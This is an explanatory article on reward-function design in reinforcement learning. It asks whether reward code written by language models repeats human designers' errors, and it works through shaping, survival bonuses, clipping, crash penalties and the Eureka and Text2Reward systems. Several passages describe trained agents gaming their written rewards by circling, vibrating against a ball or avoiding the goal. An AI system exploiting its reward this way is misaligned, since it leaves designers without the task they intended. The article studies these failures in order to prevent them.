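# Reward functions written by language models, and whether they repeat human designers' errors

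## How reward functions are written, and the question of shared errors

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts itself to get higher numbers in future. In most robotics research, the numbers come from a reward function, a short piece of code written before training begins. Engineers used to write this code, but since 2023 several research groups have used large language models, which produce text and code by predicting how a passage continues. A person describes the task in English, and the model returns a reward function in Python. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first such systems and reports that its reward functions outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks.

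Ma and colleagues cite a survey by Serena Booth and colleagues in which 92% of the researchers and practitioners polled said they design rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were sub-optimal. Language models learned to program from text that people wrote, which very likely included a good deal of sub-optimal reward code. So the models may have learned people's mistakes as well as their skills in writing reward functions.

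### A robot hand turning a block

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter on the standard formalism, calls the learner the agent and everything outside it the environment. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward.

For example, in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2018) trained a five-fingered robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom to turn a block on its palm until the block matched a target orientation, at which point a new target appeared. The state is the whole physical situation at one moment, including the block's position, orientation and speed, and the angle of every joint. A controller rarely receives the full state, and this one received the fingertip positions, the block's position and the rotation still separating the block from its target. An action was a small change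 to the desired joint angles, made about twelve times a second. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, in this case a neural network.

Training adjusts the policy to raise its expected return, the total of the rewards still to come. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey, write the return from step t as

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

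where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The policy for the block needed about 100 years of simulated experience, which OpenAI's computers got through in roughly 50 hours.

The hand's reward function had only three terms. At each step, the hand received dₜ − dₜ₊₁, where dₜ is the angle between the block's current and desired orientations, plus 5 for reaching a target and minus 20 for dropping the block. If the hand turns the block ten degrees towards the target and then ten degrees back, the two difference rewards cancel (ignoring discounting), so it gets no net reward for rocking the block.

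The 5 points already mark success, but a reward that arrives only at the goal is sparse. An untrained policy, acting at random, may almost never reach the goal, which gives training nothing to learn from. The added term rewards each bit of progress, which makes the reward dense. Engineers call such additions shaping, meaning extra reward that guides learning towards the goal. Yang and colleagues describe a trade-off between sparse rewards, which are simple to specify and leave the method open, and dense ones, which speed up learning but take more expertise to write and give the policy one more thing to exploit with every added term.

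People still write these reward functions much as they did in 2018. The human-written function in *Tactile In-Hand Object Rotation* (2026) again rewards progress in rotating the object about the commanded axis, with a bonus for bringing points on the object close to their targets.

### Intended reward, written reward and task metric

People use the word "reward" loosely for things that can disagree with each other.

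The intended reward is the function that would express exactly what the designer wants. For the hand, it would cover turning the block to its target without gouging the block, straining the tendons or pinching a bystander. Designers don't write this function down, usually because they can't. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) builds this into its formal set-up, in which the true reward is unavailable and learning uses a proxy for it.

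The written reward is the code that training actually uses, such as the three terms above.

The task metric is the score researchers use to judge the finished policy. Ma and colleagues call it the fitness function. Andrychowicz and colleagues counted consecutive successful rotations, and stopped counting when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one goal without reaching it, or completed 50 rotations. A policy with a median of 50 in simulation had a median of 13 on the physical hand.

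Even a small design choice can make the written reward differ from the intended one. Suppose an engineer rewards a robot hand for the block's angular speed, reasoning that a block must move to be turned. A policy can then accumulate return by shaking the block back and forth around a single pose. *Rotating without Seeing* (2023) instead rewards the angle turned in each step, up to a cap, so small movements back and forth cancel out.

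The written reward can also differ from the metric, sometimes on purpose. *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (2026) scores hands by net rotation rate over 30 seconds, but one term of the training reward adds reward only while the object turns at between 0.25 and 1.5 radians per second. A policy that turned the object at a steady 2 radians per second would miss that reward but score higher on the metric than one that stayed within the range.

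A good score also doesn't guarantee that the designer got what they wanted. In *A System for General In-Hand Object Re-Orientation* (2021), the trained hand throws the object into the air with a spin and catches it just as its orientation matches the goal. The paper presents this as a dexterous skill, which seems fair for a toy block. The same throw would spill a full cup of coffee, but the score would be the same if the metric checked only orientation. Ma and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with a simulated humanoid whose metric was running speed. After a person described in words how the gait should improve, the revised reward produced a slower runner, which a large majority of 20 users preferred.

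Reward hacking is behaviour that scores high on the written reward without doing what the designer intended. Yang and colleagues give the classic example of a boat-racing game in which the agent kept circling a small area to collect the same items and never finished the race. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) credits Skalse and colleagues with a formal definition, under which a proxy is "unhackable" if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. This is a strict standard, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability alone does not determine whether the trained policy will do well or badly.

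In practice, researchers watch for a symptom of exploits. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) looks for training steps where the proxy score rises while an independent measure of the task falls. It warns that this method misses exploits that were present from the start.

Doubling every number in a reward function leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so a numerical difference alone is not a reward error. An error changes which behaviour is best, or how behaviours rank. Even then, it does not always lead to hacking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes one harmful kind of error that gives a bad output a middling reward, too low to make it the best option but high enough for the policy to stall near it. For example, a hand that earns a small, steady reward for gripping the block might just keep gripping it for a long stretch of training. An engineer who sees this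 will probably blame the learning algorithm, at least at first.

### Letting a language model write the code

In Eureka, the language model (GPT-4) receives a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, with any existing reward code removed. It writes 16 candidate reward functions. The system trains a policy on each candidate and scores the policies with the task metric, which for the hand is the number of consecutive times the object comes within 0.1 of its target orientation. The model then receives the best candidate, with a summary of how each reward term behaved during training, and writes 16 more. A run has five rounds. *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a version of this loop for a real hand with touch sensors. It chose among candidates using short training runs, then trained a policy on the best one for much longer. One-shot generation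 uses the model's first answer, with no revision after training. Revision can matter. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a model's first attempt at a key-and-door puzzle gave a reward of 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, and the final version dropped that bonus.

Language models can supply reward without writing any code. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 a description of what an agent had done, asked whether it met the user's objective, and used the answer as the reward. The model can misjudge, but its errors do not appear as a badly chosen formula that anyone can read, whereas reward code can be compared with an engineer's term by term.

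### Three claims that can fail separately

The suspicion that models repeat human errors bundles together three claims:

1. Generated reward functions use human conventions, the habitual forms of reward code such as distance terms, caps and action penalties.
2. They do so because of the text the model learned from.
3. The errors that result coincide with the errors human designers make.

We can check whether the conventions are there by reading the code, but it is much harder to establish where they came from. Yang and colleagues describe the first stage of a language model's training as predicting the next token (roughly, the next word) over massive and diverse bodies of text, and the model could pick up habits that way. The habits could also come from the prompt, or from the problem itself, since two engineers who had never met would both think of measuring how far the block is from its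 target.

Ma and colleagues print a model-written reward function for turning an object to a target orientation. It combines an exponential of the remaining rotation, a capped bonus for having a fingertip close to the object, and a penalty on angular velocity. Any engineer in the field would recognise the style, but Eureka's prompt explicitly recommends exponential transformations, so the exponentials are weak evidence about what the model learned in training.

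The penalty looks like a mistake. When the object's angular speed ω exceeds 0.5, the code deducts 0.2 × exp(−5(ω − 0.5)), which is about 0.2 just above the threshold and about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5. The penalty therefore shrinks as the object spins faster, which is backwards if it was meant to discourage fast spinning. This may not have harmed training. Although the code looks conventional, it isn't enough to show whether a human would have made the same mistake, because two designers can use the same form and misuse it in different ways.

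The second claim describes "distillation" only in the loose sense of habits absorbed from text. In machine learning, the word means training one model, often a smaller one, on the outputs of another. Field and colleagues do this with policies. Their teacher policy has access to the object's exact pose and velocity in simulation, their student policy has only touch and joint sensing, and training minimises the squared distance between the student's action and the teacher's. The teacher is identifiable, and the gap between teacher and student can be measured. A language model trained to predict the next word in a huge mixture of text has no identifiable teacher for reward design and no comparable measure, so how far it has absorbed human designers' habits has to be inferred from the code it writes.

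Whether models and people make the same errors is the least studied of the three questions. A direct test would need many tasks, reward functions for each task written by both people and models, and enough knowledge of the intended reward to identify the errors in both. No published study appears to have done this.

### A second designer as a check

Shared errors matter because a second designer is a useful check only where it errs differently from the first. If the engineer who rewarded angular speed asks a language model for its own reward function, and the model rewards progress towards the target, the two functions will rank a rattling policy differently, and she can tell from the disagreement that something may be wrong. If the model also rewards speed, the functions will agree, and she will probably trust hers more than before because the two designs look independent. The task metric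 might still catch the rattling, but people write the metric too and could make errors in it.

Eureka's sampling has the same problem. Ma and colleagues argue that because the model's outputs are independent draws, the chance that every one in a batch is buggy falls exponentially with batch size. This works very well for random faults: if half of all draws fail to run, all 16 draws in a batch will fail about once in 65,000 batches. But the draws come from one model and one prompt. If a misconception appears in 99 draws out of 100, all 16 will contain it about 85% of the time, and such code usually runs without raising an error. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a method from Ramé and colleagues that averages several learned reward models to smooth out their idiosyncratic errors. An error common to all of those models would also survive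 the averaging.

Errors that language models share with human designers are easier to catch because people already know where to look for them. An engineer who has watched a robot hand rattle a block will check a model's reward function for the flaw that caused it. A mistake no human would make can go unnoticed because nobody thought to test for it.

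## The habits human reward designers share, and how each one fails

A typical reward function for a simulated walking robot reads

r = w₁v + b − w₂‖a‖²

where v is forward speed, b is a small bonus for every step the robot stays upright, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared motor commands. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each part counts. *Mujoco* (2020), a programmer's blog post, reprints code of this kind from Gym, a popular library of training environments. The Farama Foundation's *mo-humanoid*, a documentation page, gives the weights for the humanoid task in Gymnasium, Gym's successor: 1.25 for speed and 0.1 for the motor commands.

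That one line contains a weighted sum, a survival bonus and an action penalty. Designers also use distance terms, exponentials, progress bonuses and clipping. They have good reasons for using all of these, but any of them can go wrong.

### Distance and progress

A distance term is the simplest way to make a reward dense:

r = −d

where d is how far the agent is from where it should be.

Rewarding an agent for being in the right place can fail because being there is often only a sign of doing the task well. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a racing-game agent, built by Jaritz and colleagues, that earned reward for staying near the middle of the track. The cars stayed in the middle, although good racing drivers cut corners, and Jaritz and colleagues acknowledged that this kept the cars from the best trajectories.

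Many designers put the distance inside an exponential:

r = exp(−d/T)

The temperature T sets how fast the reward fades as the agent gets further away. The reward always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easy to combine with other terms. mujocolab's robot-training library has a posture term of this type, which squares the joint errors before applying the exponential.

T is hard to choose because a value large enough to reward progress far from the target also gives the agent less reason to finish precisely. If T is 0.1, an agent that moves from 1 metre away to 0.9 metres gains about 0.00008, too little to affect training much. If T is 1, the same move gains 0.039, about 500 times as much, but the last centimetre is worth only about a tenth of what it is when T is 0.1.

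A progress bonus rewards the change in distance:

r = dₜ − dₜ₊₁

The block-turning hand had a term like this, in which losses cancel gains. If the designer leaves out the losses, the agent can gain reward by going in circles. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm wanted a simulated bicycle to balance and ride to a goal. The agent earned reward whenever it got closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved further off, so it kept circling near its starting point, at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

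Klassen's course slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), reduce the bicycle problem to four positions in a row, with the goal after the last one. Each move loses 1 point, except the final move into the goal, which earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal except the last. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back again gains 1 point. Riding straight from the far end to the goal earns 106 points in total. The bicycle can raise that total by going back and forth first, and without discounting there is no limit to the gain, so it can always score more by delaying the finish.

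The fix is to also deduct 3 points for every move away from the goal. A step forward still earns 2 points, a step back now loses 4, and the round trip loses 2, as it did before the bonus.

### When shaping is safe

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the original reward R a shaping reward

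F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where a is the action and s′ the state that follows. The theorem states that every policy that is optimal under R + F is also optimal under R, and vice versa. In Klassen's example the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, and 9 at the goal.

To see why it works, add up the shaping rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each one:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

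When the discounted shaping rewards are added up, the potentials between the first and last states cancel, leaving only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) after n steps. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Klassen points out that this holds for every policy, not only the best one, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal, which matters because training rarely finds the best policy.

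The theorem requires that the potential depend only on the state and that the shaping term use the same γ as training. If γ is 1, every policy must also be guaranteed to reach a final state that gives no further reward.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any shaping reward that lacks this form may make a worse policy optimal. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024), another set of course slides, explains that for each such reward there is some environment where it changes the optimal policy. That may not be the environment the designer is using, which is probably why many careless bonuses do no visible damage. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended Ng and colleagues' result by characterising all the transformations that preserve optimal policies.

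Parr mentions that people sometimes skip the discount and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). A little algebra shows what this does:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is safe. The rest is a small extra reward for being in a state with high potential. If Φ is −d and γ is 0.99, the designer has unintentionally added a distance term of −0.01d. The hand's progress term was of this kind, but the effect is small and the hand still learned to turn the block.

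A much bigger departure is to give the agent Φ itself as a reward at every step. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares this "direct" shaping with potential-based shaping on a walking robot. Direct shaping keeps rewarding the robot for holding a good posture, while potential-based shaping rewards it for improving its posture.

Potential-based shaping in effect changes where the learner starts. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner whose initial value estimates come from Φ makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. According to Knox and colleagues, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning similarly recommends putting hints about good behaviour in the initial policy or the initial value estimates, and using the reward only to specify what the designer wants achieved.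 A bad potential can still slow learning, but experience eventually corrects the error.

### What a bonus on every step adds up to

A survival bonus adds b to the reward for each step the robot stays up. In Gymnasium, a robot counts as "healthy" while its height stays within a set range, and the designer can end the episode when it leaves that range. The bonus gives a robot that can't yet walk something to learn first.

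An agent that collects b on every step and never finishes has a return of

b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ)

A bonus of b on every step, collected forever and discounted by γ, adds up to b/(1 − γ), which is 10 when b = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. If reaching the goal earns g and ends the episode, the agent gives up all later bonuses in exchange for g, so finishing is worthwhile only if g is greater than b/(1 − γ). The distance to the goal doesn't matter, because discounting shrinks g and the lost bonuses equally. With these values, the best policy is never to reach the goal if g is 5, and to go there if g is 50.

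If someone raises γ to 0.999, the bonuses add up to 100 and the 50-point goal is no longer worth reaching, even though nobody has edited the reward function. A time limit lowers the total instead. With 200 steps left and γ at 0.99, the bonuses are worth about 8.7 rather than 10.

Risk can make an agent avoid the goal even when reaching it earns the larger reward. Parr gives the example of a bicycle that earns one reward for balancing and another for reaching the goal, where turning towards the goal might cause a fall. Suppose the goal is worth 12, endless balancing is worth 10, and the bicycle falls on one turn in five. The attempt is then worth 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, so the bicycle does better by circling forever. A designer who compared only 12 with 10 would think the reward function was fine. In Parr's other example, a robot footballer rewarded for touching the ball "vibrates" against it and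 never tries to score.

A penalty on every step can fail in the opposite direction. At −0.1 per step, an agent that can't find the goal has an expected loss of 10 in the long run. If falling over ends the episode with a penalty of only 5, the agent loses less by falling over as soon as possible.

The same calculation applies to any term that stays positive while the agent waits. An exponential distance term gives a reward of nearly 1 per step close to the goal, so hovering there indefinitely gives a discounted total of nearly 100 when γ is 0.99. The language model's bonus of 0.01 for each step holding a key, mentioned earlier, would give a total of 1, also with γ at 0.99.

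### Penalties on effort

The usual action penalty is

r = −w‖a‖²

The penalty saves energy, protects the motors and discourages twitching, which may be harmless in simulation but damages a real gearbox. The mujocolab library also has ready-made penalties for abrupt changes in commands, high-frequency jitter, joints that exceed their soft limits, and electrical power use.

If the weight on the effort penalty is too high, the best policy is to do almost nothing. Gymnasium's humanoid has 17 motor commands, each between −0.4 and 0.4, so the sum of their squares is at most 2.72. At a weight of 0.1, full effort reduces the reward by 0.27 per step, which the robot can offset by moving at 0.22 metres per second. At a weight of 10, it would have to move at about 22 metres per second, far faster than any human sprinter, so it would probably learn to move as little as it could.

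The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, a guide to using new robot models with the library, recommends setting the weight to 0 for prototyping and increasing it as needed. This is sensible, but it means designers choose the weight by watching how the agent behaves.

Reward functions for driving often penalise particular manoeuvres. Knox and colleagues found one that penalised changing lanes and another that encouraged steering straight at all times. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over when a pedestrian beside it starts behaving unpredictably.

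### Clipping

Clipping limits how large any single reward can be. A well-known example is the deep Q-network (DQN), a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) reports that during training, every positive reward became 1, every negative reward became −1, and zero stayed zero.

The 2013 paper clipped rewards so that it could use one learning rate for every Atari game. Maximum scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). The 2013 paper warned that clipping could hurt the agent's performance, since the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. Castro (2025) also objects, in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, that the agent sees no difference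 between a reward of 1 and a reward of 1,000.

van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, showed what this does to behaviour. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a pellet earns 25 points and eating a ghost can earn 1,600. After clipping, both earn 1. The agent is now maximising how often it scores, and it shows no more interest in ghosts than in pellets.

Their alternative, Pop-Art, leaves the rewards alone and rescales what the network has to predict. The network estimates future return, and Pop-Art subtracts a running mean μ from each training target Y and divides by a running standard deviation σ:

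Ỹ = (Y − μ)/σ

Whenever μ or σ changes, the method also adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions, converted back to game points, stay the same. Without clipping or Pop-Art, the typical size of the training updates varied across games by more than six orders of magnitude. Clipping reduced this to almost four, and Pop-Art to less than two.

With Pop-Art the agent learned to hunt ghosts. It did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of 57 games, with a median improvement of 0.4% and a mean improvement of 34%, so scores rose a lot on some games and fell on others. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent shot the mothership to reach the next level, which earned many points quickly. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that earned more points over a longer game. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the agents' short planning horizon. Clipping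 distorted the reward but happened to make up for another weakness in the set-up, so a designer looking only at the final score would have no reason to remove it.

Clipping is still in use. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains its Atari agents on rewards of −1, 0 and 1 and reports their performance in unclipped game points.

### Weighted sums and the price of a crash

Most practical reward functions are weighted sums:

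R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

A good drive, for example, depends on progress, safety, the law, fuel and the passengers' comfort, among other things. Training needs a single number, so designers have to weight these factors and combine them. The weights determine how much of one factor is worth giving up for another, and people are bad at setting them.

Suppose a reward function gives a car 1 point per kilometre and deducts C points for a crash. On a 10-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway scores 5 − C, and a car that stays parked scores 0. If C is 3, the car that crashes scores 2, which is more than the parked car scores.

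Raising C to 20 fixes the ranking, but a policy that crashes often can still score as well as a parked car. One that completes 60% of its trips and crashes halfway through the others averages 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−15) = 0, the same as staying parked, and it crashes once every 20 kilometres. With 1 point per kilometre, driving scores higher than parking as soon as the car averages more than C kilometres per crash, so a designer who wants to require a million kilometres between crashes must set the penalty at a million points.

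Knox and colleagues did these calculations for published reward functions. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied 10 in detail, usually with the authors' help. They applied eight "sanity checks". Failing any of the first four identifies a problem with the reward function, and failing any of the last four is a warning.

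| Sanity check | What counts as a failure | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewarding a way of driving, with no guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 papers shaped their rewards, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preference order | Scoring a clearly worse drive above a better one | 7 of 9 functions scored a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Accepting more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 functions |
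| Loopholes | Encouraging bad behaviour that agents learn | No catastrophic case; one limited case, the racing car |
| Missing attributes | Ignoring an outcome that matters, such as comfort | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Counting the same outcome twice | No count |
| Trial and error | Tuning the reward until the agent does well | 8 of 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | Leaving out details such as the discount factor or the time step | 9 of 10 papers |

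For the risk check, Knox and colleagues compared the functions with a rough estimate of how often a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes. None of the nine functions demanded safer driving than that. The most cautious one would have approved a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from the racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by road-safety standards.)

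These designers all set the crash penalty too low, but they need not have copied each other. Early in training, a heavy penalty can teach the car to stay parked, which will tempt an engineer to lower the penalty until the car moves. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves. Engineers who do neither will all end up with penalties that are too small.

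Designers' handling of shaping is harder to excuse. Of the 10 papers Knox and colleagues studied closely, 8 clearly used shaping. None of the 8 described which part of the reward was shaping and which was the real aim, or discussed whether the shaping could change the optimal policy. Parr claims in slides that "everybody changed how they do shaping" after the 1999 theorem, but the theorem seems to have had much less influence than that, at least in driving research.

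### Thirty experts and a thirsty agent

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched people write reward functions, whereas published papers show only the final version. They recruited 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, from four American research universities. Each participant had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty.

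The grid has food in one corner and water in another. The agent's score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. The reward function has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

The correct reward function is easy to write. It gives 1 when the agent is fed and 0 when it is hungry, regardless of thirst, and any of the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of the participants added shaping, and 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid.

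One participant in a study by Booth and colleagues gave a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for neither. The best policy under these numbers is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though they seem a reasonable ranking of how pleasant each state is. At a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that only drinks and never eats gets 0.3 per step, which adds up to 30. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants chose numbers by judging how good each state was, while only 30% mentioned rewards accumulating over time. They consider this the main cause of the invalid reward functions.

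Mistakes were also more common when the food and water were farther apart. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners, so at least 11 people wrote a function that worked in the first layout and failed in the second. In the smaller of the two grids, the walk from water to food takes 3 to 9 steps. An agent has a 73% chance of walking 3 steps without getting thirsty again, but only a 39% chance of walking 9. A longer walk therefore makes it more attractive to stay at the water and collect the bonus.

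This is fairly direct evidence that human designers make the same mistakes, even when they work separately. The source of the mistakes is less clear. The participants may well have taken similar courses, which could explain the overlap. But Booth and colleagues point out that Knox and Stone had found the same short-sightedness in non-experts who trained agents by giving them feedback. That suggests it comes at least partly from how people naturally think about rewards, and that better teaching would not remove it entirely. The study is limited because it used one toy task and most of the participants were students.

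Trial and error also led participants to discard some better reward functions. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had earlier dropped a function that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions for the same task and ranked them by the scores of the resulting agents. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07. A reward function copied from a paper may therefore fail in a new set-up even if it worked as the paper described.

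### What the textbooks advise and what the libraries contain

Sutton and Barto tell designers to use the reward to communicate what they want achieved, not how. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give nearly the same advice in their standard textbook on artificial intelligence. A student who followed it would leave out most of the reward terms in this section.

But textbooks offer little help with what to write instead. Knox and colleagues counted four paragraphs in Sutton and Barto's textbook on designing a reward when no performance metric is available. Booth and colleagues also found that Sutton and Barto break their own rule in one example, where they encourage the agent to explore by giving it r + κ√τ instead of the plain reward r. Here κ is a constant and τ is a number of time steps.

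University courses teach these failures. Klassen's slides cover the circling bicycle, and Parr's cover the vibrating footballer. Brad Knox's lecture, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, has separate parts on misalignment caused by shaping, trial and error, and discounting.

Students then use a library where someone has already written the reward. The Farama Foundation states the goal of the humanoid task as walking forward as fast as possible without falling over. That goal doesn't include saving energy, yet the reward includes a penalty for effort. By the textbooks' rule, the penalty looks like advice on how to walk. An engineer might reply that energy use matters for any physical robot, and Knox and colleagues list fuel consumption and vehicle wear among the things a driving reward may need to measure. The same line of code can be part of the aim in one project and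 shaping in another, and a programmer who copies it can't tell which it was.

Library defaults also change a reward function's effect. Mujocolab's library multiplies every reward term by the length of a time step unless the user turns this off. This keeps the total survival bonus the same when the robot makes more decisions per second, but it also shrinks one-off rewards. A 100-point reward for reaching a goal becomes 2 points at 50 steps per second and 1 point at 100, so the survival bonus still grows relative to the goal reward. Castro notes that in Atari games, losing a life ends the episode by default in the popular libraries CleanRL and StableBaselines3, but not in Dopamine or Gymnasium. This choice can greatly affect an agent's performance.

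Designers also pick up ideas from each other. Booth and colleagues list folklore among the strategies their experts relied on. One participant, deciding how to set up the training, said, "I've heard that reward scaling is pretty important".

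## How human conventions enter reward code written by a language model

If a language model writes a reward function containing exp(−d/T), the exponential distance term that many human designers use, it may have learned the habit from reward code in its training text. Alternatively, the person who wrote the prompt may have recommended exponentials, or included a human-written function with an exponential that the model copied.

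All three routes produce the same line of code, but only the first is inheritance from training text. An engineer can rule out the other two by editing the prompt, whereas she can't change what the model was trained on. The route also affects who else is likely to follow the same convention. A model that gets it from a prompt shares it with the few researchers who wrote the prompt and everyone who reuses it, while a model that gets it from training text may share it with the whole field.

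Three systems from 2023 all used GPT-4, but their designers left it very different amounts of the work.

### Filling in a form

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, left the language model little to choose except numbers. They wanted to let people direct a simulated robot dog, or a robot arm with a five-fingered hand, in plain English.

Their system calls GPT-4 twice. In the first call, GPT-4 fills in a form that describes the robot dog's posture and movement. One line gives the height of the torso, with a default of 0.3 metres, the dog's normal standing height. Other lines cover tilt, heading, speed and the position of each foot. If the user types "sit down", GPT-4 might enter 0.1 metres for the height and keep most of the other defaults. In the second call, GPT-4 turns the completed form into a short program made of functions that Yu and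 colleagues wrote. The researchers include an example program in the prompt and forbid GPT-4 to invent its own functions.

The functions set the parameters of a reward with a fixed form:

R(s, a) = −Σ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Each residual rᵢ is the gap between a quantity and its target ψᵢ. The norm nᵢ turns the gap into a penalty that is smallest when the gap is zero, and wᵢ is the weight. Yu and colleagues squared the gaps, so the term for torso height h is −1.0 × (h − ψ)². With a target of 0.1 metres, a dog whose torso is at 0.3 metres loses 0.04 reward per step, and a dog at the target height loses nothing.

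This system uses a planner instead of training a policy. At every step, the planner searches in simulation for the sequence of actions that earns the most reward over the next short period.

Yu and colleagues chose which quantities to measure, how to score them (by squared distance from a target) and the default weights, which are 1.0 for torso height, 0.6 for pitch and 0.1 for forward speed. GPT-4 set the targets and could switch terms off. When the planner produced movements too violent for a real robot arm, the researchers wrote another term by hand to keep the arm steady. Conventions in these reward functions are therefore evidence of the researchers' habits, and almost no evidence of GPT-4's.

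Their experiment without the form is more informative about GPT-4. When they asked for a reward for opening a drawer, GPT-4 often rewarded only the drawer being open and left out a reward for moving the hand to the handle. The form makes this omission unlikely, because its required first line names the object the palm should move close to. Rewarding a robot for approaching an object is a very common kind of shaping. GPT-4's frequent omission of it therefore counts against the idea that a model reproduces such habits automatically because it has read about them, at least for a 2023 model working with an unfamiliar set of functions.

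Yu and colleagues were not surprised that a model trained on general text could not directly write a reward for a specific robot, so they put much of the design in the prompt. They acknowledge that fixed terms make the system more stable but less flexible. For example, it can't express a reward that changes over time.

### Copying from an example

In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for a complete reward function. Their prompt describes the simulated environment as a set of short Python classes. The robot has a gripper position and joint speeds, a cube has a position and an orientation, and a function called check_grasp reports whether the gripper is holding something. The prompt also lists library functions, such as one for combining rotations.

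Before GPT-4 writes any code, Xie and colleagues also tell it what a reward function for this kind of task typically contains: the distance from the gripper to the object, the difference between the object's current state and its goal, and a "regularization of the robot's action", which means an action penalty. Later in the prompt, they suggest a staged reward, written as nested if-else statements, because it could make training more stable. They also ask for a dense reward, naming the function compute_dense_reward and passing it the robot's action.

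With this prompt and no example, GPT-4 wrote a reward function for lifting a cube that follows the list closely. It has terms for distance and the cube's height, a bonus for grasping, and an action penalty with a comment explaining that very big actions are unwanted. The simulator's human-written function for this task has no action penalty. The prompt is enough to explain why the model's code was more conventional in this respect.

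In a second version of the system, Xie and colleagues added an example to the prompt. They kept a pool of tasks with working reward code, found the task whose description was most similar to that of the new task, and pasted in its code. They left out the human-written code for the new task so that GPT-4 couldn't copy it.

They print the results for two similar tasks. In Lift Cube, the robot raises a cube by 0.2 metres, and in Pick Cube, it moves a cube to a target point. In the table, d is the distance from the gripper to the cube. Like a decaying exponential, 1 − tanh(5d) is 1 when d is zero and falls towards 0 as d grows.

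| Reward function | Reward for approaching | Grasp bonus | Reward on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift Cube, human | 1 − tanh(5d) | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Lift Cube, GPT-4 with an example | 1 − tanh(5d) | 1 | 5 |
| Lift Cube, GPT-4 without an example | −0.4d | 0.2 | None |
| Pick Cube, human | 1 − tanh(5d) | 1 | 5 |
| Pick Cube, GPT-4 with an example | 1 − tanh(5d) | 0.25 | 2.25 |
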